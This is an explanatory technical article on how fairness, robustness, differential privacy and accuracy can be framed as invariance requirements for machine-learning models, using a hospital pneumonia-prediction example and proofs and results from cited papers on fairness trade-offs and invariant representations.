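# Invariance conflicts in trustworthy machine learning: fairness, robustness, privacy and accuracy

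## What does it mean for a model to be invariant, and which goals ask for it?

A machine-learning model is invariant to a change when its behaviour stays the same after that change. Engineers and regulators want several kinds of invariance from one model. It should not treat people wrongly because of their race or sex (fairness), it should keep working in a new place or on slightly altered inputs (robustness), and it should not reveal whose records it learned from (privacy). They also want it to be accurate. These goals can conflict, and whether an apparent conflict is real depends on which change and which part of the model's behaviour each goal concerns.

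Our example is a model that predicts pneumonia from patient data, mainly chest X-rays, at several hospitals. $X$ denotes the features the model receives, and $Y$ is the outcome, 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The protected attribute $A$ is a trait, here sex, that should not lead to wrongful differences in treatment. The environment $E$ is a source of data with its own conditions, here the hospital. The model turns $X$ into a risk $f(X)$ between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the risk into a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$.

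*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) defines invariance relative to a set of admissible changes to the process that generates the data. A model is invariant if its behaviour or performance stays stable across all the distributions those changes produce. "Behaviour" can mean the prediction for one patient, the spread of predictions over a population, the average loss, or the trained model itself. So calling a model invariant makes sense only if we name both the changes and what stays stable.

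### One patient, with a different sex

The most personal version of the demand concerns a single patient. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every patient with features $x$ and attribute $a$, and every other possible value $a'$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a).$$

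The left side is the prediction for this patient as she is. The right side is the prediction for the same patient had her sex been different, with everything that sex influences changing along with it.

That last condition separates counterfactual fairness from simply editing the "sex" field in the record. A model that never receives the field passes the editing test automatically, but Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that other features often reveal the attribute anyway. Kusner and colleagues show with an insurance example that leaving $A$ out can even create the unfairness. Aggressive driving $U$, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group buy red cars more often but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, redness is $X = \alpha A + \beta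 U$ and the accident rate is $Y = \gamma U$, so

$$Y = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}(X - \alpha A).$$

A regression on both car colour $X$ and group membership $A$ can subtract the group's taste for red and recover aggressiveness, so its predictions are counterfactually fair. An insurer that used a regression on car colour alone would charge the group more, even though its members do not drive more aggressively.

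Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the patient's unobserved background factors from the record, set $A$ to the other value, and recompute everything downstream. This requires equations for how $A$ affects the other variables, and a decision about what else would be different in the counterfactual world. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine a Black defendant named Bob and ask whether "Bob, but White" was born to White parents and grew up in the same neighbourhood. Similarly, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, observe that a male version of a woman's X-ray might need a different torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and presentation of disease. It is not obvious which of these differences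 a disease model should ignore.

### Groups of patients

Group criteria avoid imaginary patients and compare real populations. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equalized odds requires the same distribution among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

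In the hospital, equalized odds means that the model detects the same share of sick women as of sick men, and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy women as of healthy men. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal detection rates among the sick ($Y=1$). Calibration by group compares patients with the same risk score instead of the same true outcome. Among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% of the women and about 30% of the men should have pneumonia: $P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s, A=a) = s$ for every score $s$ and group $a$. The fairness gap is the difference between groups in whichever of these rates an auditor chooses.

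Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Second, if the base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome) differs between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows.

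Researchers disagree about whether demographic parity, a group criterion, also ensures counterfactual fairness for individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two notions are basically equivalent. Silva (2024) responded with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Each patient's score is some measurement minus the mean for their sex, divided by the standard deviation for their sex. If the measurement is normally distributed within each sex, the scores have the same distribution among women and men, which is demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness requires that a woman with a score of 2 would also have scored 2 as a man. Her expected score as a man is $2\rho$, with variance $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's measurements as a woman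 and as a man. Only $\rho = 1$ guarantees that she keeps her score, and we cannot estimate $\rho$ from any dataset because nobody appears in it as both.

Silva, a co-author of the original definition, grants that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity coincide under strong causal assumptions, for instance that a single background term determines a person's measurement in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. No experiment can test that assumption. Counterfactual fairness also does not always produce demographic parity. A model may use a feature that sex does not cause but that is correlated with sex in the data, and its predictions will then differ between the groups. Silva's counterexample refutes the claim that the two notions are equivalent in general.

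### Several hospitals

A model meets a distribution shift when the data in use differ from the data in training. Risk invariance is the demand that such a shift leave the model's average loss unchanged. Write the loss on a distribution $P$ as $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, where $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, call $f$ risk invariant across a family of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ if

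$$R_{P}(f) = R_{P'}(f) \quad \text{for all } P, P' \in \mathcal{P}.$$

In their family, the overall rate of pneumonia and the way disease and sex affect an X-ray stay fixed, and only the association between sex and disease varies. They built training data in which 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. A standard neural network learned to use sex as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in training but not reliably elsewhere, and its performance fell as the association weakened or reversed. Binkyte and colleagues use a looser formal condition for robustness, requiring only that the loss stay bounded across environments.

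A hypothetical example shows how these demands differ. North Hospital and South Hospital each have 1,000 women and 1,000 men. At North, 400 of the women and 200 of the men have pneumonia, while at South, 200 of the women and 400 of the men do. One model has the same error rates for both sexes, and another flags the same share of women and men at North. Each model flags the same share of sick women at both hospitals, and the same is true for healthy women, sick men and healthy men.

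| | Equal-errors model | Equal-flags model |
|---|---|---|
| All patients flagged at North (women / men) | 38% / 24% | 31% / 31% |
| Sick patients flagged (women / men) | 80% / 80% | 70% / 95% |
| Healthy patients flagged (women / men) | 10% / 10% | 5% / 15% |
| Flagged patients at North who are sick (women / men) | 84% / 67% | 90% / 61% |
| Wrong predictions at North | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Wrong predictions at South | 13.0% | 10.5% |

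The equal-errors model satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, and its loss is the same at both hospitals. The equal-flags model satisfies demographic parity at North but none of the other properties in the table. At South it violates demographic parity too, flagging 18% of women and 47% of men. It is not risk invariant because its loss differs between the hospitals, even though the loss is lower at South.

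The equal-errors model is risk invariant only for the shift between these two hospitals, which have the same total number of sick patients. At a third hospital where half of all patients had pneumonia, it would be wrong 15% of the time. The table also doesn't show whether the model's answer for an individual depends on their sex. The model could reach its 80% by relying on one sign of disease in women and another in men, and many patients would then get a different answer if their sex were different.

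### A few pixels, or one record

Robustness has a second common meaning, which has nothing to do with hospitals. A model resists small input changes at $x$ if

$$\hat{Y}(x + \delta) = \hat{Y}(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le r,$$

where $r$ might allow each pixel to brighten or darken by one percent. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, because the condition must hold for the worst $\delta$ an attacker could pick, and it must hold image by image rather than on average. A new scanner that alters every pixel a good deal lies outside the set, so a model could pass this test and still fail at the next hospital.

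The changes need not be numerically small. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies tests that swap "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food" in a review and check that the predicted sentiment does not change. Its condition is $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z, z'$ of a variable $Z$ that should not affect the prediction. This has the same form as counterfactual fairness, but $Z$ can be anything, such as the genre of a film.

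Privacy moves the change from the patient in front of the model to the data behind it. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are identical except that one contains a single extra record, and let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the standard definition. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

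$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, unrelated to the pixel change above. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues report that simple database queries typically use an $\varepsilon$ below 1, while deep learning usually allows values up to 10. The formal guarantee at the upper end is weak. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives advice on how to judge such claims.

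The definition also depends on what counts as a record. CheXpert, the public collection that Makar and D'Amour used, holds 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. If each X-ray is a record, the guarantee for a patient with four X-rays is much weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$. A hospital that wants to protect patients has to count all of a patient's images as one record.

Differential privacy does not limit what the model learns about groups. If thousands of records show that women at North have pneumonia more often, a private model can learn that pattern and use it in its predictions, because the pattern does not depend on any single record.

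### Encoding an attribute and using it

A neural network turns an image into a representation, a list of internal numbers $Z$, which its final layer weighs to produce the prediction. Petersen and colleagues say that a representation encodes an attribute $A$ if someone could infer $A$ from $Z$ better than chance. Medical models commonly encode demographic attributes. For example, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin disease all carry information about age, race and sex.

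A model can encode an attribute without using it to make predictions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy task in which the same two features are used to sort objects by colour and by shape, but with different weights. Suppose disease is encoded in the sum $z_1 + z_2$ and sex in the difference $z_1 - z_2$, and the two are unrelated. A patient's sex can then be recovered completely from the representation, but a final layer that predicts disease by adding the two features does not use it.

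Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both quantities on 230,697 X-rays from one American hospital. They took the representations of six image models, four trained on everyday pictures and two on biomedical images. They subtracted the part that a linear regression could predict from an attribute, retrained a linear disease classifier, and recorded how much its AUROC fell. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier could predict sex from the representations with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the disease classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, and removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop of the 24 attributes.

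This is good evidence that what a model encodes is a poor guide to what it uses, but it covers only linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97. In a further test on five attributes, a nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking, though demographic traits still had a small effect. The drop also measures statistical dependence, so it doesn't show whether a model relies on heart failure itself or on something in the image that accompanies it.

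Requiring a representation $Z$ to be invariant is stronger than requiring predictions to be invariant. If $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups, every prediction computed from $Z$ satisfies demographic parity. If $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same outcome, every such prediction satisfies equalized odds. The reverse does not hold, because a final layer can discard group information that $Z$ still contains. Petersen and colleagues also point out that the word "encode" can be misleading. If pneumonia is more common among women, a representation that captures only lung disease will still be statistically associated with sex.

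### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. Two variables can also be associated without an arrow between them, either because they share a common cause or because of selection, which means that the data include only some people. For example, if a hospital X-rays men at a check-up but women only when they cough, sex and pneumonia will be associated in its files even if neither affects the other.

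Predicting pneumonia from an X-ray is anti-causal, because the model infers a cause, the disease, from its effect on the image. The patient's sex also affects the image. Predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors is causal, because those factors help cause the disease.

Whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$ determines which group criterion a counterfactually fair model satisfies. A counterfactually invariant model can depend only on the part of $X$ that $A$ does not influence. When $Y$ causes $X$ (the anti-causal case), that part is an effect of $Y$, so it is associated with $A$ only through $Y$ and is independent of $A$ among patients with the same outcome. Veitch and colleagues prove that the model then satisfies equalized odds. When $X$ causes $Y$ (the causal case), if $A$ and $Y$ are associated through a common cause and not through selection, that part of $X$ is independent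 of $A$, and the model satisfies demographic parity.

Passing the individual test implies passing the group test, but not the reverse. Anthis and Veitch prove full equivalences for particular sources of bias in the data, but they assume that no causal effects cancel exactly, which excludes constructions like Silva's rescaled score. They also assume that the protected attribute and the outcome do not affect each other.

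### Which goal demands what, and what counts as a conflict

This side-by-side treatment of fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability as invariance requirements comes from Binkyte and colleagues, who argue that causal knowledge can soften or resolve the conflicts between them. They consider robustness only to distribution shift. The table adds robustness to small input changes and splits fairness into its several criteria.

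| Goal | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | One person's protected attribute and all that it causes | That person's prediction |
| Demographic parity | The group | The distribution of predictions |
| Equalized odds | The group, among people with the same outcome | The distribution of predictions |
| Calibration by group | The group, among people with the same score | The share who have the outcome |
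| Robustness to shift | The environment | The average loss |
| Adversarial robustness | The input, by a small amount | The prediction |
| Differential privacy | One record in the training data | The distribution of trained models, nearly |
| Explainability | Irrelevant features | The prediction |

Explainability is the hardest of these goals to describe as an invariance, because it also requires sensitivity. Binkyte and colleagues want the prediction to stay the same under irrelevant changes only, and to respond to relevant ones in a predictable and meaningful way. Somebody has to decide which changes are relevant before anyone can test this. Accuracy is missing from the table because it is not an invariance. A model can become more accurate by using any signal that predicts the outcome, whether that signal is a patch of fluid in the lung or the make of the scanner.

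A model that calls every patient healthy is useless, yet it meets the requirements in almost every row of the table. It treats women and men alike, it is wrong for 30% of patients at both North and South, and changing the pixels never changes its output. Its $\varepsilon$ is 0 because it ignores the training data. Two requirements therefore conflict only if no useful model can meet both, and "useful" has to be defined by a number, such as a maximum error rate. At North, 400 women and only 200 men are sick, so any model that flags equal shares of women and men must be wrong about at least 200 of the 2,000 patients. Demographic parity therefore conflicts with an error rate below 10%, and no algorithm or extra data will change that. It is compatible with an error rate of 14%, which the equal-flags model achieves.

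Other losses of accuracy come from the training method. Ponomareva and colleagues hold that, with enough data and computation, a private model can often be almost as accurate as an ordinary one, so a loss of accuracy in a small private training run may be due more to the size of the run than to privacy. Makar and D'Amour found something similar for equalized odds. One training method that enforced it directly had to split each small batch of X-rays by diagnosis before comparing the sexes, which left few images for each comparison and made the estimates unstable. That method traded accuracy for fairness, while on the same data a reweighting method that compared the sexes across the whole batch was less prone to the trade-off.

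## What does it cost to hide group membership from a model?

At North Hospital, a model that flags equal shares of women and men must be wrong about at least 200 of the 2,000 patients. This minimum is one case of a general theorem about demographic parity. The theorem matters because a popular family of fairness methods guarantees demographic parity by altering a model's representation until nobody can tell from it which group a patient belongs to.

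### Equal flag rates, unequal base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the base rates, $q$ for the share of patients the model flags in each group, and $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ for the error rates. If 30% of a group is sick and the model flags 20% of it, the model must have missed at least 10% of the group. In general, the share flagged can differ from the share sick only through errors, so $\text{Err}_a \ge |p_a - q|$ in each group $a$. Adding the two groups gives

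$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|.$$

The last step uses the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from $p_0$ to $q$ plus the distance from $q$ to $p_1$ is at least the distance from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The proof does not depend on the algorithm or the amount of data.

Suppose the base rates are 30% and 10%, and the model flags 20% of each group. If each group has 1,000 people, 300 in the first are sick and the model flags 200, so it misses at least 100 sick people. In the second, 100 are sick and the model flags 200, so at least 100 healthy people get a false alarm. If the model ranks patients perfectly, each group has an error rate of 10%, and the two rates sum to exactly 20 points. Any shared flag rate between 10% and 30% then gives the same sum, and any rate outside that range gives a larger one. Flagging 40% of everyone, for example,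 gives error rates of 10% and 30%.

So at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The theorem gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so the overall error rate can be much lower than 10%. If 90% of all patients belong to the first group, a model could flag 30% of all patients, make no errors in the first group, and be wrong about 20% of the second. Its overall error rate would be only 2%.

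Partial parity allows a lower minimum error. If the groups' flag rates differ by some gap, their error rates must sum to at least $|p_0 - p_1|$ minus that gap, so a 5-point gap in the example reduces the minimum sum from 20 points to 15.

All of these errors are measured against the recorded outcome. Suppose 20% of each group is really sick, but doctors overdiagnose the first group and underdiagnose the second, so the records show 30% and 10%. A model that flags exactly the people who are really sick would not match the records for 10% of each group, and an evaluator would score it as badly as the model above. Whether the 20 points are a real loss therefore depends on why the recorded base rates differ, which the theorem does not cover.

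### Equal error rates and calibration

Equalized odds avoids this problem, since a perfect predictor satisfies it whatever the base rates. But when prediction is imperfect, equalized odds can conflict with calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: scores are calibrated in each group, sick people have the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy people. Equalized odds for scores implies the last two conditions.

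A short calculation shows why. Let $s_1$ be the average score of the sick and $s_0$ the average score of the healthy, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

$$p_a s_1 + (1-p_a)s_0 = p_a, \quad\text{which means}\quad s_0 = \frac{p_a}{1-p_a}(1-s_1).$$

If the base rates differ, the fraction takes two different values, and the equation can hold for both groups only when $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$. The model then gives every sick person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

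For yes-or-no predictions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an exact relation between the base rate $p$, the precision (the share of flagged people who are sick), the share of sick people the model misses, and the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags):

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{share missed}).$$

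If a model has 80% precision and misses 20% of the sick people in both groups, its false alarm rates will differ when the base rates are 30% and 10%, as before. Of 1,000 people in the first group, 300 are sick and the model finds 240 of them. At 80% precision it flags 300 people in total, so 60 of the 700 healthy people, or 8.6%, get a false alarm. Of 1,000 people in the second group, 100 are sick and the model finds 80 of them. It flags 100 people in total, so 20 of the 900 healthy people, or 2.2%, get a false alarm. A healthy person in the first group is almost four times as likely to be flagged. An engineer could equalize the false alarm rates only by letting the precision or the share of sick people missed differ between the groups.

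Chouldechova worked out how false-positive rates depend on reoffense rates to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score of how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the score were equally precise for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false-positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

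*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines demographic parity and equalized odds under unequal base rates, where they also conflict. If a model flags a share $t$ of the sick and a share $u$ of the healthy in both groups, it flags $u + p_a(t-u)$ of a group with base rate $p_a$. The two groups' flag rates therefore differ by $|p_0-p_1|(t-u)$. For the equal-errors model at North, with $t$ = 80%, $u$ = 10% and base rates of 40% and 20%, the difference was 14 points. The difference vanishes only when $t = u$, and a model that flags the sick and the healthy at the same rate is useless. Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity, because calibrated scores average 30% in one group and 10% in the other. So when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect risk score can fully satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

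### Training against an adversary

The usual way to remove group information from a neural network is to train it against an opponent. An encoder $g$ turns the input into a representation, and a predictor $h$ turns the representation into a risk. A second network $d$, the adversary, receives the same representation and tries to recover the group. Training looks for

$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_Y\big(h(g(X)),Y\big) \;-\; \rho\, L_A\big(d(g(X)),A\big),$$

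where $L_Y$ is the loss in predicting the outcome, $L_A$ is the adversary's loss in predicting the group, and $\rho$ sets how much the adversary counts. The adversary learns to guess the group better, while the encoder learns to make its guesses worse without spoiling the prediction of disease. If the removal works, the adversary ends up no better than someone who always guesses the larger group.

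Even if the adversary fails to predict a person's group, another network might succeed, as in Kim and colleagues' test with sex. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) develops a conditional version of the method, which aims at equalized odds by comparing groups only among people with the same outcome.

Zhao and Gordon tested the ordinary version on the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records, where the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. They trained the same network without an adversary and with one at four values of $\rho$. The table also includes the minimum that their theorem gives once we allow for the remaining difference in flag rates.

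| Weight $\rho$ | Difference in flag rates (points) | Men's error plus women's (points) | Theoretical minimum (points) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 | 20.1% |

Zhao and Gordon interpret these results as confirming their theory. The results are consistent with it, but the actual errors are far above the theoretical minimum in every row, so the theorem explains little of their size. With $\rho = 5$, the difference in flag rates had fallen by more than four fifths, while the overall error had risen by less than one percentage point. Raising $\rho$ to 50 reduced the difference by another 0.4 points but added 3.5 points of error. The theoretical minimum hardly changed between those two rows, so the last increase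 in error seems to come from the training method rather than from parity itself.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that invariant representations bring the groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the outcomes contain little noise. On the Adult data this benefit was slight. The difference between men's and women's error rates was 11.5 points without the adversary and 11.2 points with the most heavily weighted one.

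### Hospitals in place of groups

Engineers use the same technique to adapt a model to a new environment. Suppose North has X-rays with diagnoses and a new hospital has X-rays without them. An adversary tries to tell from the representation which hospital an image came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Engineers hope that a predictor trained on North's diagnoses will then work at both hospitals.

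The proof above still holds if we replace the group $A$ with the environment $E$. If the representation has the same distribution at both hospitals, the model flags the same share of patients at both, and its error rates at the two hospitals must sum to at least the difference in how common the disease is. With pneumonia rates of 30% and 10%, a model that misclassifies 5% of patients at North will misclassify at least 15% at the new hospital. Reducing the error at North while keeping the two distributions equal raises that minimum.

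Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a result of this kind with another measure of distance between distributions, the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Err}_{\text{old}} + \text{Err}_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_{\text{old}},Y_{\text{new}}) - d_{JS}(Z_{\text{old}},Z_{\text{new}})\Big)^2.$$

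The bound holds whenever the outcomes differ more between the hospitals than the representations do. If the outcome rates are 30% and 10% and the representations match perfectly, it guarantees only about 2 points of error, compared with 20 from the simpler argument.

Matching can fail even when outcome rates are equal. In their worked example, a single measurement runs from −1 to 0 at the old hospital, where the upper half of patients are sick, and from 1 to 2 at the new one, where the lower half are sick. A model can diagnose everyone correctly by calling a patient sick if the measurement lies between −½ and 1½. Adding 1 to every old measurement and subtracting 1 from every new one matches the hospitals, so that both run from 0 to 1. The sick are still the upper half at the old hospital and the lower half at the new one, so whatever a model predicts for a given value is right at one hospital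 and wrong at the other, and the two error rates always sum to 100%. Neither bound reveals this problem, because half the patients are sick at each hospital. Matching fails here because it removes the information about which hospital a measurement came from, and the correct diagnosis depends on that information.

Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers on one collection of images and used an adversary to adapt them to another, in four pairings of three collections whose digits occur in different proportions. Matching the collections raised accuracy on the new one quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, but further matching gradually lowered it, even though accuracy on the original collection kept improving. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ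 between environments, and proposes matching images within each outcome class instead.

The same theory applies to groups and hospitals because the mathematics does not depend on what the hidden attribute stands for. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every possible representation by how much information it holds about the outcome and how much about the attribute. The ideal representation would hold all the information about the outcome and none about the attribute, but it cannot exist if the two are associated, because the outcome itself carries information about the attribute. For example, if two equal-sized groups have rates of illness of 30% and 10%, someone who knows only whether each person is sick can guess their group correctly 60% of the time. The framework also covers privacy in the sense of stopping others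 from inferring a sensitive trait, which is a different guarantee from differential privacy.

### Patients with different severity

Matching groups' representations only among patients with the same outcome removes the problem of unequal base rates. Petersen and colleagues argue that this form of invariance is still too strict, because patients with the same diagnosis can differ in ways that matter.

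Suppose that half of the men with pneumonia have a severe case, but only a fifth of the women do. The representation must have the same distribution among sick women as among sick men. If it sorts the men correctly into mild and severe cases, it must place 50 of every 100 sick women among the severe cases, although only 20 of them belong there. The predictor then treats at least 30 women with mild pneumonia like men with severe pneumonia, but it does not treat men with mild pneumonia this way. The only alternative is to stop distinguishing mild from severe cases in anyone.

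So matching can require a model to treat similar patients differently, which many people who asked for matching wanted to prevent. This happens inside the encoder, so an auditor who looks only at the final layer won't see it. The encoder also has to detect signs of a patient's sex to shift her representation in the right direction.

Differences in how hard patients are to diagnose cause a similar problem. Breast tissue can obscure part of a chest X-ray, so a model should be less confident about some women than about men with the same disease, but matched representations prevent this. Matching also conflicts with calibration again, because it requires risk scores to have the same distribution across groups, both among the sick and among the healthy. Petersen and colleagues note that equal error rates for yes-or-no predictions are a much weaker requirement, which an engineer can meet without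 matching representations.

They go further and suggest that encoding group membership may sometimes help. A model that picks up the relevant anatomy directly, on a continuous scale, may work better for patients who fall between the usual categories than one that receives "male" or "female" as an input. A similar concern lies behind race-free clinical formulas. They call this picture idealized, and whether a given model learns such features is an empirical question.

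Petersen and colleagues say invariance can still help when a new hospital supplies images but no diagnoses, and that a mild penalty on group information may avoid the worst effects of strictly requiring invariance. They also warn that a representation matched on one dataset may not be matched on another. However, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models encoding less group information were fairer at new hospitals.

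### When removal can work

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked when removing group information could improve a model's accuracy for the groups it serves. They divide the features of an image into those the disease causes, here $X_D$, and those the protected attribute causes, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_D$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if $X_A$ says nothing further about the recorded outcome once we know $X_D$:

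$$P(Y \mid X_D, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_D).$$

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition. The disease may be more common in one group (prevalence). It may look different, for instance because doctors diagnose one group later (presentation). Or doctors may label the same disease differently depending on the group (annotation).

Their argument has five steps.

1. Given enough data, standard training encodes the features that help to predict the outcome and ignores the rest.
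2. Removal has an effect only if standard training would have encoded group information. By step 1, this happens only if $X_A$ helps to predict the outcome in the training data, which means that the training data are biased.
3. A representation that is independent of the group depends on $X_D$ alone.
4. Removal is harmless only if the representation tells us as much about the outcome in the test data as the whole image does. The information in the whole image is $I(Y;X_D) + I(Y;X_A \mid X_D)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A representation computed from $X_D$ can hold at most the first term, so the second must be zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
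5. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. Removal therefore either has no effect or does harm.

Researchers usually make a test set by randomly splitting one dataset, so the training and test data have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say this explains why earlier benchmarks found no consistent gain from removing group information. Their result covers more kinds of bias than Zhao and Gordon's, but it doesn't quantify the loss.

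Two of the steps are open to challenge. Step 1 assumes unlimited data. Jones and colleagues grant that a model trained on too few examples may pick up irrelevant group features, and that removing group information might then help by keeping the model simpler. They doubt this matters much for today's large datasets.

Step 3 is a more serious problem, because a representation can use $X_A$ and still be independent of the group. The car insurance regression in Kusner and colleagues' example did this when it used group membership to recover aggressive driving, which was independent of the group. When groups differ only in presentation and have equal base rates, a representation may therefore hide the group without losing information. When the base rates differ and the image reveals the group, any correction of this kind loses information, because predictions that keep all of it must average 30%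 in one group and 10% in the other, while predictions that hide the group must have the same average in both.

If the training data are biased and the data in use are not, the contradiction in step 5 disappears and removal might help. Jones and colleagues hypothesized that whether it helps depends on the kind of bias in the training data. They also hypothesized that it depends on separability, meaning how easily a classifier can recognize the group from the image.

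They tested both on five medical image datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of eye images. Pairing each dataset with age, sex, race or skin type as the attribute gave 11 combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions by altering the data for half of the sick patients in one group. They blurred those patients' images (presentation), dropped the patients from the data (prevalence), or relabelled them as healthy (annotation). They then compared standard training with two adversarial methods, one ordinary and one conditional, in 660 training runs.

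When they trained and tested on the original data, the ordinary method matched standard training or did worse for both groups in all 11 combinations, losing up to about 20 percentage points of accuracy. When they trained on biased data and tested on the original data, it helped only with blurred images where separability was high, and raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy by a few points at most. With dropped or relabelled patients, it helped little and at worst lost more than 20 points.

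Separability predicted these results fairly well. Across the 11 combinations, separability and the change in accuracy had a Kendall's $\tau$ (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1) of 0.60 for the unaltered group ($p$ = 0.010) and 0.56 for the altered group ($p$ = 0.017). With the conditional method, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.60, respectively. Jones and colleagues suggest that when group features are hard to pick out, they are entangled with disease features, so removing the group features damages the disease features too.

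These correlations are weaker evidence for the second hypothesis than they appear. The six combinations with the highest separability all come from the two chest X-ray collections, and the five with the lowest all come from skin and eye images. The X-ray collections are also much larger, so dataset size or image type could explain the pattern just as well. The five steps also don't explain the losses on the original data. If those data are unbiased, removal should have no effect, and a drop of 20 points must come from the way the adversary trains.

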